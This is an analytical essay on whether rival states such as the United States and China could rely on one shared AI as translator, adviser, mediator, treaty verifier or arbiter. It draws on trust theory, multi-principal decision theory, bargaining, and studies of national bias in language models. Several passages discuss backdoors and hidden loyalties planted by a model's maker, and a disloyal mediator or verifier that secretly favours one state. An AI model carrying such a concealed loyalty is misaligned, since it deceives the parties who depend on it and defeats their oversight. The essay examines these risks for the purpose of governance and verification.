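# Whether rival states could ever trust the same AI system

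## What a shared AI would do for rival states, and what trusting it means

A shared AI is a single AI system that two rival states both rely on for advice, mediation, or checking that each keeps to a treaty. The United States and China are the pair that matters most. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, calls them the two dominant actors in AI development and geopolitics. The most likely builder is one of the two states or a company under its jurisdiction. The other state would then depend on its rival's product when dealing with that rival.

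Rob Wiblin, host of the podcast 80,000 Hours, raised this problem with the researcher Carl Shulman in the interview *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across the full range of mental work.) Wiblin imagined a US State Department with a very good model for working out agreements with other countries. He said it would be even better if the Chinese government believed the same model, especially about dealings between the two countries. He asked how adversaries could both be confident that the model "isn't going to screw over one party" through a backdoor, a hidden change by its makers that alters its behaviour in response to a secret trigger.

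Shulman's answer depended on timing. Once the science of AI is textbook knowledge, each state can train its own adviser and the problem looks fairly easy. The hard period comes earlier, while one state or company has a large lead. The state that is behind can do little to test the leader's model, and the leader may refuse to hand the model over because it provides much of the leader's bargaining power. Yet this is also when the two might be negotiating safety standards for the next systems and a division of the proceeds, and when sound advice would help both a great deal.

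### What a language model is

The systems in question are language models, which produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units connected to one another. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. Programmers train the network on examples instead of writing rules for it to follow. The training procedure runs the examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, until the network does well.

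The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world but has no settled way of behaving towards a user. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward outputs they like and penalise those they dislike. This stage takes less computing and more human labour, and it shapes much of what a diplomat would notice in a model, such as how cautious it is, what it refuses and how it handles a disputed border. Pretraining also affects these behaviours, since the text used to train a model has its own slant.

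After training, the model is in effect a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model, copy it or alter it. Some developers publish their weights, which are then called open weights. Others keep them and let customers reach the model only through the company's servers. The inner workings of models remain poorly understood, according to the same report, and even an inspector who has the file cannot read through the numbers and list what the model will do. Any working model also has ordinary software around it, such as filters, search tools and the code that lets it carry out long tasks. A suspicious state has to examine that software too because, as Shulman noted, it can hide a conventional backdoor.

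### The possible roles, from translator to arbiter

How much trust a shared AI needs depends on its role. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, argue against asking whether a model is "good" at foreign policy in general. They divide the work into bounded tasks: mapping the actors and their constraints, detecting signs of escalation, generating options, reviewing draft language, and tracking compliance with an agreement. These tasks correspond fairly well to a progression of roles a shared AI could fill.

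A shared AI needs the least trust when it translates and gathers facts. It gives both delegations the same translation of a text, or the same summary of what each government has said about a disputed reef. A disloyal system could slant a word or leave out an awkward fact, but the damage would usually be small because each side has linguists and analysts who can check the output against the original.

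An AI that advises both sides does more, because each government separately asks it what the other is likely to do and which course would serve its own interests best. The danger is that the advice could be biased. In Shulman's domestic example, someone deciding how to regulate OpenAI consults ChatGPT, and the advice turns out to favour OpenAI. A state whose adviser favoured its rival could follow bad advice for years without learning that it was bad, because nobody sees how the other course would have turned out. The state would also have revealed its worries through its questions.

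A mediator is a third party that passes on information and proposes terms but cannot impose them. To do the job well, it needs to know what each side would accept. Suppose two states are negotiating a common ceiling on missile launchers. One wants a high ceiling but would accept one as low as 600, and the other wants a low ceiling but would accept one as high as 900. Any number in between is better for both than no deal, and an even-handed mediator might propose 750. A mediator that secretly favored the second state would propose 600. The first state would find this acceptable and sign, never learning that it could have gotten a higher ceiling.

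The treaty verifier examines evidence and reports whether each side is complying with the treaty. Parts of this role have already been proposed. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. In *Inspections without Inspectors*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, Morić and Korda (2025) propose an interim arrangement that replaces on-site inspection with satellites. States would open silo doors as satellites pass overhead, mark their mobile launchers with codes visible from space, and let AI-assisted image analysis detect, classify and count nuclear bombers. The proposal does not depend on both states using the same AI, but a shared one would prevent disputes over differing counts. If that AI were disloyal, it could overlook one side's extra bombers, and the other side would keep to limits that its rival had already broken.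 It could also falsely accuse one side of violations, giving the other a pretext for leaving the treaty.

The highest role is the binding arbiter, whose rulings both states promise in advance to obey. In the other roles, a government can still ignore the system's output as a last protection. Here it either cannot do so or can only by openly breaking its promise, and a disloyal ruling could lose it everything the two states had put in dispute. Pozniak and Sania would rule the role out, at least for now, because they want responsibility to return to an accountable human decision-maker at each point in the work.

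### Trust as reliance under risk

In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, the sociologist James Coleman treated trust as an action with consequences, not merely a feeling of confidence. One of his examples is a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros late on a Friday because a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release one of his ships without £200,000 in cash. The manager at Hambros arranged the payment within minutes, with no contract or paperwork. The bank would gain interest and future business if the shipowner was honest and solvent, and lose £200,000 if he was not.

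Coleman pointed out that the manager was weighing the same three things as anyone placing a bet: the possible gain, the possible loss and the chance of winning. The reasoning carries over to a state that is considering a shared AI. Call the gain G if the system is sound and the loss L if it is not, count staying away from the system as zero, and let p be the state's confidence that the system is sound. On average, relying on it brings

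pG − (1 − p)L

and this is positive when

p > L / (G + L).

Coleman wrote the same condition in terms of odds: p/(1 − p) must exceed L/G.

Suppose a sound treaty verifier would bring a state a gain of 10, by letting it build fewer weapons, while a disloyal one would bring a loss of 90, by hiding a rival's build-up. The threshold is 90/100, so p must exceed 0.9. A state that is 95% confident expects a net gain of 5 (9.5 minus 4.5). A state that is 80% confident expects a net loss of 10 (8 minus 18) and should decline, even though it thinks the system is four times as likely to be sound as not. For translating published documents, suppose the gain is still 10 but the loss is only 2, because the state's own translators would soon notice a slant. The threshold drops to 2/12, or about 0.17, so a government could have good reason to use the system even if it believed the system was probably biased.

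The numbers are invented, and the rule simplifies the real decision. It assumes a party with no aversion to risk, but governments are risk-averse when national survival is at stake. Pozniak and Sania note that states cannot test a product on live crises and improve it as they go. Each state also has its own G, L and p, and a shared AI needs both states above their thresholds at once. The builder knows what it put into the system and may be nearly certain that it is sound, while its rival has much less evidence.

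A further difficulty is that the more a rival depends on an AI, the more reason the AI's maker has to plant a hidden loyalty in it, whereas in an ordinary bet the size of the stake doesn't affect the chance of winning. Shulman made a related point about military suppliers, that sabotaging a Boeing product would gain the saboteur less than a secret password to the AI systems a state's armed forces depend on. So as the stakes rise, p is likely to fall while the threshold rises.

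Coleman observed that p, the trustee's reliability, is often the least known of the three quantities, and that this is why bankers spend so much effort on information. Little public information exists on how reliable AI is in statecraft. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records, mainly by title and abstract, and found 12 papers that evaluated AI on foreign policy. Five dealt with real-world statecraft, and the other seven used stand-ins such as the board game *Diplomacy*. Governments may hold classified evaluations, but a secret American test would do little to raise China's confidence in a shared system.

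In commerce, a guarantor can also settle this kind of doubt. The bank in Amsterdam paid out because Hambros, not the unknown shipowner, owed it the money. In Coleman's account, an adviser risks only a reputation for good judgment, while a guarantor risks its own resources. An AI has no resources to lose, though its maker does. But when the maker is the rival state, the other side has no more reason to trust its guarantee than its word.

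### Verification, or reliance without goodwill

States have long used verification to make agreements with governments they did not trust. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. A state in the role of Prover tries to show that it is complying, and a Verifier examines the evidence. The paper assumes that states will cheat if they can get away with it, so compliance depends on the chance of getting caught rather than on goodwill. Its historical example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which became possible after new ways of checking missiles made more deals realistic.

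Verification lowers the confidence a state needs by reducing the loss it expects from a disloyal system. In the treaty verifier example, with G = 10 and L = 90, if the state's own satellites would expose four out of five false reports before they did any harm, the expected loss from a disloyal system falls from 90 to 18. The required confidence then falls from 0.9 to 18/28, or about 0.64, even though the state thinks no better of its rival.

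Even with verification, states still need some trust. US Secretary of State George Shultz, in 1988 testimony on the 1987 treaty quoted by Harack and colleagues, said there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but that the treaty's layers of procedures were enough for effective verification. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2025) counts political judgment among the traditional elements of verification, along with cooperative procedures and national technical means (a state's own satellites and sensors). Somebody has to decide whether ambiguous evidence amounts to a breach. According to *The Closing Window*, major powers also need a minimum of trust before they can agree on a verification regime.

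A shared AI complicates matters because the AI itself is under suspicion. Harack and colleagues exclude agreements that concern only intentions, since a Verifier can check acts and their observable results but not states of mind. They do include covert sabotage, such as a delivery of chips that the sender has secretly modified to serve its own ends. A model with a planted loyalty is the software equivalent. The loyalty is in the model's weights, which a state could in principle hold and examine, but examining them may not reveal it.

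### Five requirements

For a shared AI to be sound in the sense of the threshold, five separate things have to be true of it:

- It has a fair aim. The system acts for two principals, the parties on whose behalf it works, and their interests conflict. Both must be able to accept what it is trying to achieve.
- It shows no measured bias. Tests on disputed questions find no consistent lean towards one state, including a lean that nobody intended and that came from the training text.
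- It has no hidden loyalty, meaning no concealed disposition to favour one party, whether at all times or only under certain conditions.
- It keeps secrets. What one state tells the system does not reach the other, or the company that runs it.
- Neither side can seize control of it. That covers the weights, the hardware and the authority to change the system or switch it off, since an update can undo everything that earlier tests established.

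A failure on any one of the five can turn reliance into a loss, so doubts about them add up. If the five were independent, a state that was 95% sure of each would be only about 77% sure of all five. To pass the threshold of 0.9 in the treaty case, it would need to be about 98% sure of each.

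## What it means for one AI to serve two opposed states

An adviser to one government can aim to serve that government's interests, but an AI shared by two opposed states cannot do this for both. Telling it to be neutral does not specify what it should do instead. The most precise proposals come from a branch of economics concerned with how one decision-maker should act for several people who disagree.

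### A fixed weight for each side

Economists describe how much a party wants an outcome by a number, its utility. They assume that a rational party picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each is. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a planner who chooses for a group, is rational in this same sense, and follows the group whenever its members are unanimous. Economists call this last condition the Pareto principle. As *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) recounts, Harsanyi proved that such a planner has to be a utilitarian, who maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. For two states the sum is

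w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where the weights w₁ and w₂ express how much each state counts. Suppose plan X is worth 10 to the first state and 2 to the second, while plan Y is worth 5 and 6. With weights of 0.5 each, X scores 6 and Y scores 5.5, so the AI recommends X. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, X scores 5.2 and Y scores 5.6, and the AI recommends Y. Much of the argument over a neutral AI would be an argument over these two numbers.

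*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that Harsanyi's result holds approximately when its assumptions nearly hold. But Harsanyi also assumed that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is, and even a small departure from that assumption matters. Earlier economists had shown that when beliefs differ, a planner who respects every unanimous preference has to ignore somebody. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2025) allowed each person to hold many probability estimates, some more plausible than others. The planner still had to ignore someone unless everybody found the same estimate most plausible, however similar their views were otherwise. Rival governments seldom agree even on whether each side intends to keep a treaty.

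### Weights that follow the better forecaster

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) works out what a shared AI should do when the parties it serves hold different beliefs. Critch wanted to make joint ownership of a powerful AI attractive enough that nations would not race to build separate military systems.

They looked for a policy, meaning a complete plan of what the AI will do after anything it might observe. The policy should be Pareto-optimal: no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs on the day it signs. They proved that a policy meets this standard if and only if, for some pair of starting weights, it always picks the action that maximises

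w₁ · P₁(observations) · E₁(action) + w₂ · P₂(observations) · E₂(action)

Here P₁(observations) is the probability, under the first party's original beliefs, of everything the AI has observed so far, given the actions it took. E₁(action) is the utility the first party would expect from the action after updating its beliefs on those observations. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for the second party.

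The AI estimates each party's interests using that party's own beliefs about the world. After each observation, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to the observation, which shifts weight towards whoever predicted better. If the parties share the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, the ratio of the weights stays the same, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

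The proof starts from the fact that the AI may choose at random between policies, so the pairs of expected utilities it can offer the two parties form a convex set, a shape without dents. Each point on the edge where neither party can gain without the other losing therefore maximises some weighted sum of the parties' initial expected utilities, with weights w₁ and w₂. A single decision-maker would maximise the same sum if it believed that a coin, with chances w₁ and w₂, had decided both whose beliefs are true and whose utility counts. Evidence that fits the first party's beliefs better than the second's would make it more likely that the coin favoured the first party, so that party's utility gets more weight.

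These shifts compound. Suppose two rival states start with equal weight, and one gives each of ten unrelated events a 60% chance while the other gives each a 40% chance. If all ten happen, the first state ends up with about 58 times the weight of the second.

### The cake and the gas field

Critch and Russell give the example of a robot that divides a cake for its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice thinks there is a 90% chance it will be red and a 10% chance it will be green, while Bob's probabilities are the reverse. Each knows what the other believes.

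An even split is worth 20 to each of them. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice thinks red is 90% likely, so she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob holds the opposite belief, so he also expects 27. Both prefer this policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour, to the even split.

No fixed weighting can produce this policy. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r be Bob's. Giving Alice everything scores 30r, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r), and splitting scores 20r + 20(1 − r), which is always 20. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot therefore gives it all to Alice if r is above 2/3, gives it all to Bob if r is below 1/3, and splits it if r is in between. At exactly 1/3, splitting ties with giving Bob everything, and the robot could use the colour to break the tie, but neither option gives Alice more than half a cake, so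 she can expect at most 20. Bob is in the same position at 2/3.

If the weights can change, the colour does matter. Suppose both weights start at 0.5. When the robot sees a red cake, it multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, which leaves 0.45 and 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 13.5, splitting it scores 10 and giving Bob the whole cake scores 1.5, so Alice gets the cake. By the same arithmetic, Bob gets the cake if it is green.

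A treaty dispute can have the same structure. Suppose two states claim a gas field under the sea between them, and a shared AI will award it after a geological survey. Each state's geologists are 90% sure the survey will place the gas on their own continental shelf. Suppose also that each state values the whole field at 30, half of it at 20 and none of it at 0. When they sign, a treaty that awards the whole field based on the survey has an expected value of 27 to each government, compared with 20 for an equal division. Critch and Russell expect contracts between parties with different beliefs to contain implicit bets of this kind.

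### Agreement for opposite reasons

The two governments would sign the gas treaty because they disagree about the odds, and at least one of them must be wrong. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity". In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he imagined a poor, traditional country that unanimously wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Half the population wants it because they expect it to end the old way of life, and the other half because they expect it to leave that way of life intact. Mongin argued that their agreement gives an outside body no reason to build the bridge, since the two halves expect opposite effects. The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* gives another example, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

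Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, turned this worry into a test. A deal passes only if both parties prefer it and there is some single belief under which both would prefer it. Insurance and shared investment can pass, because they spread a risk that exists anyway. The gas treaty fails because no single belief would make both states prefer it. If p is the chance that the survey favours the first state, that state gains only when 30p is more than 20, or p is above 2/3, and the second state gains only when p is below 1/3.

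Critch and Russell's rule gives both governments what they want when they sign, while the stricter test protects them from mistakes they would regret. For rival states the stricter test looks safer, because the losing side can leave. Suppose either state can abandon the treaty and contest the field, and that a contest is worth 10 to each. A state that loses the survey would get 0 by complying, so it leaves. Both can foresee this, so each should value the treaty at 10 instead of 27 and prefer the equal division. Critch and Russell acknowledged that the gains depend on the parties' willingness to uphold the contract once the bets have been settled, and no court can make the United States or China comply. A smaller bet might survive, such as one in which the survey changes each side's share only a little, as long as the loser's share is still worth more than a contest.

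Two governments might accept a shared AI arbiter because each is convinced that an impartial judge would take its side, but such an agreement may not last beyond the first few rulings. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar case, in which two camps both welcome a two-thirds voting rule because each believes it has more than two-thirds of the voters.

The theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and has already taken it into account, but governments hide their intelligence. An earlier paper, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), points out that if Bob has seen things that Alice has not, she should treat his beliefs as evidence, and might even give up some weight in exchange for his information. For example, if a rival were unusually eager to stake a gas field on the result of a survey, a sensible government would ask whether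 the rival had already surveyed the field.

### Bargaining over the starting weights

Critch noted that a policy that serves one party and disregards the other is also Pareto-optimal. It corresponds to starting weights of 1 and 0. The theorem therefore doesn't determine the weights, and the states would have to bargain over them.

The mathematician John Nash published the best-known model of such bargaining in 1950. Let U₁ and U₂ be the two sides' utilities under a deal, and d₁ and d₂ their utilities without one. Nash's solution is the deal that makes the product (U₁ − d₁)(U₂ − d₂) as large as possible. Suppose two states are dividing a benefit worth 100, and without a deal the first could get 40 and the second 10. If the first receives x, the product is (x − 40)(90 − x), which is largest at x = 65. The first state therefore gets 65 and the second 35, which is each side's fallback plus half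 of the remaining 50. Nash's solution also stays the same if a state doubles the numbers it uses to express its utility, whereas doing so would double that state's influence in a weighted sum.

The side that would do better without a deal gets more. In a negotiation over a shared AI, that would usually be the state that leads in AI, since it could manage well with its own system. The state that is behind may call this power politics in mathematical form. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that whose interests an AI serves is a question of governance that engineering cannot settle. The starting weights are a clear example, because only the two governments can make them legitimate, whatever values the builder programs.

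### Why a state would misstate what it wants

This kind of bargaining rewards lying. If the state with a fallback of 40 convinces the AI that its fallback is 60, Nash's formula gives it 75 instead of 65. Critch listed this among the unsolved problems, along with the risk that parties would misreport their beliefs and exaggerate how much a decision affects them.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a theorem about rules that choose one option based on each party's ranking. If a rule accepts any rankings and could pick any of three or more options, then either one party dictates the result or some party can sometimes do better by misreporting its ranking. With only two options the problem disappears, since nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. A mediator could therefore put a single proposal to both states to accept or reject. But it would have to choose that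 proposal from many possible ones, and the states would try to mislead it at that stage.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applied the theorem to AI. In an assistance game, a machine acts for a person and has to learn what that person wants from their behaviour. When the machine serves several people, each has a reason to mislead it. In one experiment, two simulated people each walked a path across a small grid, and a robot inferred a common goal from both paths. The second person did best by walking honestly when their tastes overlapped with the first person's. When the two had no tastes in common, which is closer to the situation of rival states, the second person did better by taking a misleading path that drew the robot towards the squares they preferred.

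A second paper under the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), showed that a computer can quickly work out the best deception, so the difficulty of finding one offers no protection. It also described a partial remedy. If the behaviour that the machine learns from has real consequences for the person, lying can leave them worse off, and when those consequences matter enough compared with what the machine does later, honesty is always best. In the paper's example of a vote with three voters and three options, lying could benefit a voter for a third of all possible preferences when casting the vote had no consequences of its own. The share fell to a ninth when those consequences counted as much as the machine's decision.

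For states, this suggests that a shared AI should give more weight to what a government spends than to what it says it values. A government that claims to value a sea lane most should have spent money patrolling it. Unfortunately, spending is less reliable evidence when more depends on the AI's decision. Winning a territory through arbitration could be worth far more than the cost of a few years of patrols for show, and a rich state can afford to keep up the show longer than a poor one.

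Later researchers have found other settings in which a party cannot gain by misreporting its preferences. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models one in which two parties repeatedly curate a model's outputs. The paper also proves that other things the parties might want, including equal influence, are incompatible with one another.

### What current models do with several principals

Developers train most language models to satisfy one user at a time. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on tasks in which one assistant serves several people. In one task, the model had to follow the user with higher authority when, for example, a chief executive ordered a halt to a project and an engineer asked to continue it. Most models followed instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol,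 and from 94.2% to 91.2% for the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3.

Arranging a meeting among people whose needs counted equally was a task closer to diplomacy. GLM-5.3 did best, finding a valid time in 80.1% of cases. It succeeded in 85.2% of cases when participants stated all their constraints at once and 75% when they revealed only some, as negotiators normally do.

Newer models scored much higher than older ones, so such errors will probably become rarer. But Yang and colleagues supplied the rules for resolving conflicts and tested only whether the models followed them. They left how to weigh competing preferences to future work. Two sovereign states have no chief executive above them to settle a conflict. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents that answer to different principals, lists the remaining options: mutual agreement, a rule agreed in advance, or an arbiter both sides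 have accepted.

Other recent research goes in the opposite direction. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) and *Loyal Agents* (2026) are about agents that bargain for one principal and must not give anything away to the other party. Companies have an obvious use for such agents. Training a model this way would make it a better advocate for one government, but perhaps a worse starting point for a system that two rival governments must rely on.

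### Four meanings of neutral

Even if two states agreed on weights, they might mean different things by a neutral AI. They could mean that it applies the same rules to both states, or that both gain equally from it. They could also want an AI that tells the truth regardless of which side it hurts, or one that stays silent on disputed matters. A system can meet all four standards in easy cases, but the standards conflict on questions such as the status of Taiwan.

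Taiwan has had its own government since 1949. The People's Republic of China, which has never governed the island, claims it as part of its territory. The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan but sells it weapons. Suppose Washington and Beijing ask a shared AI for a background paper before crisis talks.

To treat Beijing and Taipei equally, the AI needs a rule for describing territories that it would apply to any of them. A rule based on who governs a territory would treat Taiwan as separate from China. If the AI goes by diplomatic recognition instead, its description will be closer to Beijing's position, since few states recognise Taiwan's government. Both rules are impartial in form, but each favours one side in this case.

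A truthful AI can report the facts about Taiwan, but no fact settles whether Taiwan ought to be part of China. Some honest answers would also hurt one side more than the other. An estimate that an invasion would probably succeed might encourage one, and an estimate that it would fail would weaken Beijing in negotiations. An AI that aimed at equal benefit would have to compensate the injured side by distorting another answer, and would then no longer be truthful. Sovereignty is also harder to divide than a gas field, and a state that cares about relative gains, or what it gains compared with its rival, might reject an equal benefit.

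Silence comes closest to what diplomats do, but it can hurt one side more than the other. If the AI declined to say whether a naval exercise looked like preparation for a blockade, its silence would hurt whichever side most needed the warning.

Even translation, the role that needs the least trust, runs into this conflict. In the English text of the 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations, the United States "recognizes" the government in Beijing but only "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses one verb, *chengren*, for both. A translator would have to choose between truthfully pointing out the mismatch and leaving in place an ambiguity that both governments have lived with for decades.

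Computer models have helped in negotiations before. *The computer as mediator*, an article on four such cases, including the law of the sea talks, found that models which appeared independent and credible could suggest joint gains and give negotiators a way to change position without conceding to their opponents. It warned that this kind of rational analysis might be irrelevant where basic values clashed. Taiwan's status involves such a clash, but many of the practical matters around it, such as where ships may sail and how to announce exercises, do not.

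The two states could choose a different meaning of neutral for each role. A verifier that counts missiles near the strait has to report the true number even when it hurts one side, because a count adjusted to please both is useless. A mediator can handle both delegations' proposals by the same procedure and say nothing about sovereignty. A binding arbiter would have to rule on sovereignty if the question came before it, and no ruling would benefit both sides equally, so the two governments would have to keep Taiwan's status outside its jurisdiction.

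## Measured national bias in language models

Each state will want to test a model for bias before relying on it, whichever meaning of neutral the two choose. Researchers have published many such tests since 2024, mostly on ordinary commercial and open-weight models, and the results conflict. In some tests models lean towards their developer's country, while in others American and Chinese models lean the same way.

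### How researchers measure a lean

The basic method is to describe an incident between two countries, ask the model who was in the right, then swap the countries' names and ask again. If the model excuses an American aircraft that strays over China but blames a Chinese aircraft that strays over the United States, the names alone explain the difference. Researchers also ask who was in the wrong, because some models tend to pick whichever country comes first. They can also translate the scenario to see whether language matters, and run it on models from different countries.

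In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested language models for national bias using 79 scenarios, which they filled with 28 pairs of countries and presented in English, French and Chinese. In one scenario, a military aircraft from country A enters the airspace of country B, which shoots it down and kills the crew. A blames a navigation error, and B says the intrusion was deliberate. The model must answer A or B, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each. To check for coherence, they also reversed the question. Their main analysis uses the 31 scenarios where this reversed the preference in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language.

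The results are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Zero means the model is equally likely to favour either country. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a score gives the odds. A score of +1 on favouring China therefore means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China, +3 means about 20 to 1, and −1 means about 2.7 to 1 against.

### Before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent tested seven families of open-weight models, each from a different developer, and compared each base model with the chat model the developer made from it in post-training. On a log-odds scale of favouring China, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from even. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1, which is about 21 times the base version's odds.

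Six of the seven families shifted towards the developer's country or region. The three Western ones, from Mistral, Meta and Google, all moved against China. The four Chinese families differed a good deal:

| Chinese model | Base score | Chat score | Odds for the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | 18 to 1 for China |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | 1.2 to 1 for China |
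| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | 1.1 to 1 against China |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | 2.1 to 1 against China |

Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. It favoured China most strongly over the United States (+4.34) and Japan (+4.39) and much less over Indonesia (+0.78), so much of its bias was against Western-aligned countries. Among eight invented countries, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest, although it could not have learned any facts about either.

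The evidence has several weaknesses. If each family had been equally likely to shift in either direction, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A second test that accounted for the size of the shifts gave a stronger result (p = 0.032). The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and a government would probably use a far larger one. Forcing a choice between A and B can exaggerate a preference. When Qwen could first explain its reasoning in a sentence or two, its score fell to +0.84, or about 2.3 to 1. Mistral's English score is hard to interpret because the chat model put only 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers.

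The paper's title also overstates its evidence. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model might have a lean that their test doesn't detect, and that post-training might only reveal it. Other research shows that pretraining text can create a lean. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, and found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24% for some search terms.

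Researchers gave Llama 2, one of Meta's older models, extra pretraining on government-scripted articles, followed by ordinary post-training in English. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese state-controlled news on the same topics had a weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the one trained on scripted articles denied it and cited the "people's democracy".

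These findings are compatible because the two teams asked different questions. A model could absorb official phrases about China's political system from its training text without siding with China over a downed aircraft. *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024), an earlier study of left-right politics, found a lean in most chat models but not in base models, whose answers were too incoherent to show whether they had one. A modest amount of further training moved a model to a chosen political position. A state inspecting its rival's model would therefore need records of both the initial and the further training.

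### Whether a model helps both sides equally

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured whether 12 American and 12 Chinese models agree to help a user who wants to gain power at nobody's expense, reduce another party's power, or take that power for themselves. The study collected 495,936 responses. In the part on nationality, the same request came from a user on the American side about a target on the Chinese side, and then with the sides reversed.

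Raw refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points between the two directions, but there was still a small bias. When a user wanted to reduce someone's power without gaining any, the odds of a refusal were about 17% lower if the target was on the American side. Requests to take power showed a similar but statistically uncertain pattern. When nobody stood to lose, models were more willing to help American users gain power. Models showed no detectable bias on control requests that shifted no power. American and Chinese models were biased in the same direction throughout, and the developer's country had no detectable effect.

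This result and Bladon and Bent's can both hold, because judging who was justified is a different task from deciding whether to help. A model could favour China 18 to 1 on the first while helping American and Chinese users equally. *PowerBench* also tested only finished models, while Bladon and Bent's main finding is about the change during post-training. Bladon and Bent's finished models were more alike than that finding suggests. Five of the seven scored below zero on favouring China, including two of the Chinese ones, and Baichuan was close to neutral. An average over 24 models would largely hide one outlier like Qwen.

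*PowerBench* ran its nationality test only in English and with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. The countries in the China-aligned group are also poorer, less democratic and more often under sanctions than those in the US-aligned group, and a model might react to those differences instead of to the alliance. Even so, the two studies together suggest that a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how its model will behave on a particular task. Governments would have to test the specific model in the role they intend for it.

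### History, people and the use of force

A mediator in a long-running dispute will often have to describe its history. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Russian institutes, gave four models neutral descriptions of 109 historical events, each with two opposing national viewpoints. A model could choose either viewpoint, call both correct or reject both. On disputes between the United States and China, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the American viewpoint 81% of the time and the Chinese one 19%. The Russian model GigaChat also chose the American viewpoint more often, by 71% to 14%. The study also tested a larger version of Qwen 2.5, the family that had strongly favoured China in the shoot-down scenarios. It chose the American viewpoint slightly more often, by 31% to 21%, and called both correct in 38% of cases.

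Only 14 of the events were between the United States and China, and language models drafted some of the viewpoints, so better-written American statements might explain part of the gap. The country names also affected the results. When the researchers attached each viewpoint to the wrong country, GPT-4o-mini rejected both viewpoints in 43% of cases, compared with 7% when the labels were correct.

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models about 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, without mentioning bias. Each model then received its own description in a new conversation and judged how the writer felt about the person. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering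 in Chinese did, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because both the developer and the language differ in this comparison, it can't show how much each contributes. Buyl and colleagues declined to say which models were closer to neutral, and doubted that ideological neutrality is possible.

A model can have a harmful bias without favouring either country. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tests models on foreign policy decisions such as deterrence, alliances and military intervention. According to CSIS's *Hawkish AI?*, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 tended to recommend escalation, as other Chinese models had. If a model gave this advice to both rivals in a crisis, a test that swapped the countries' names would not detect the problem, but both countries would be in more danger if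 they followed the advice.

### Censorship and official tests

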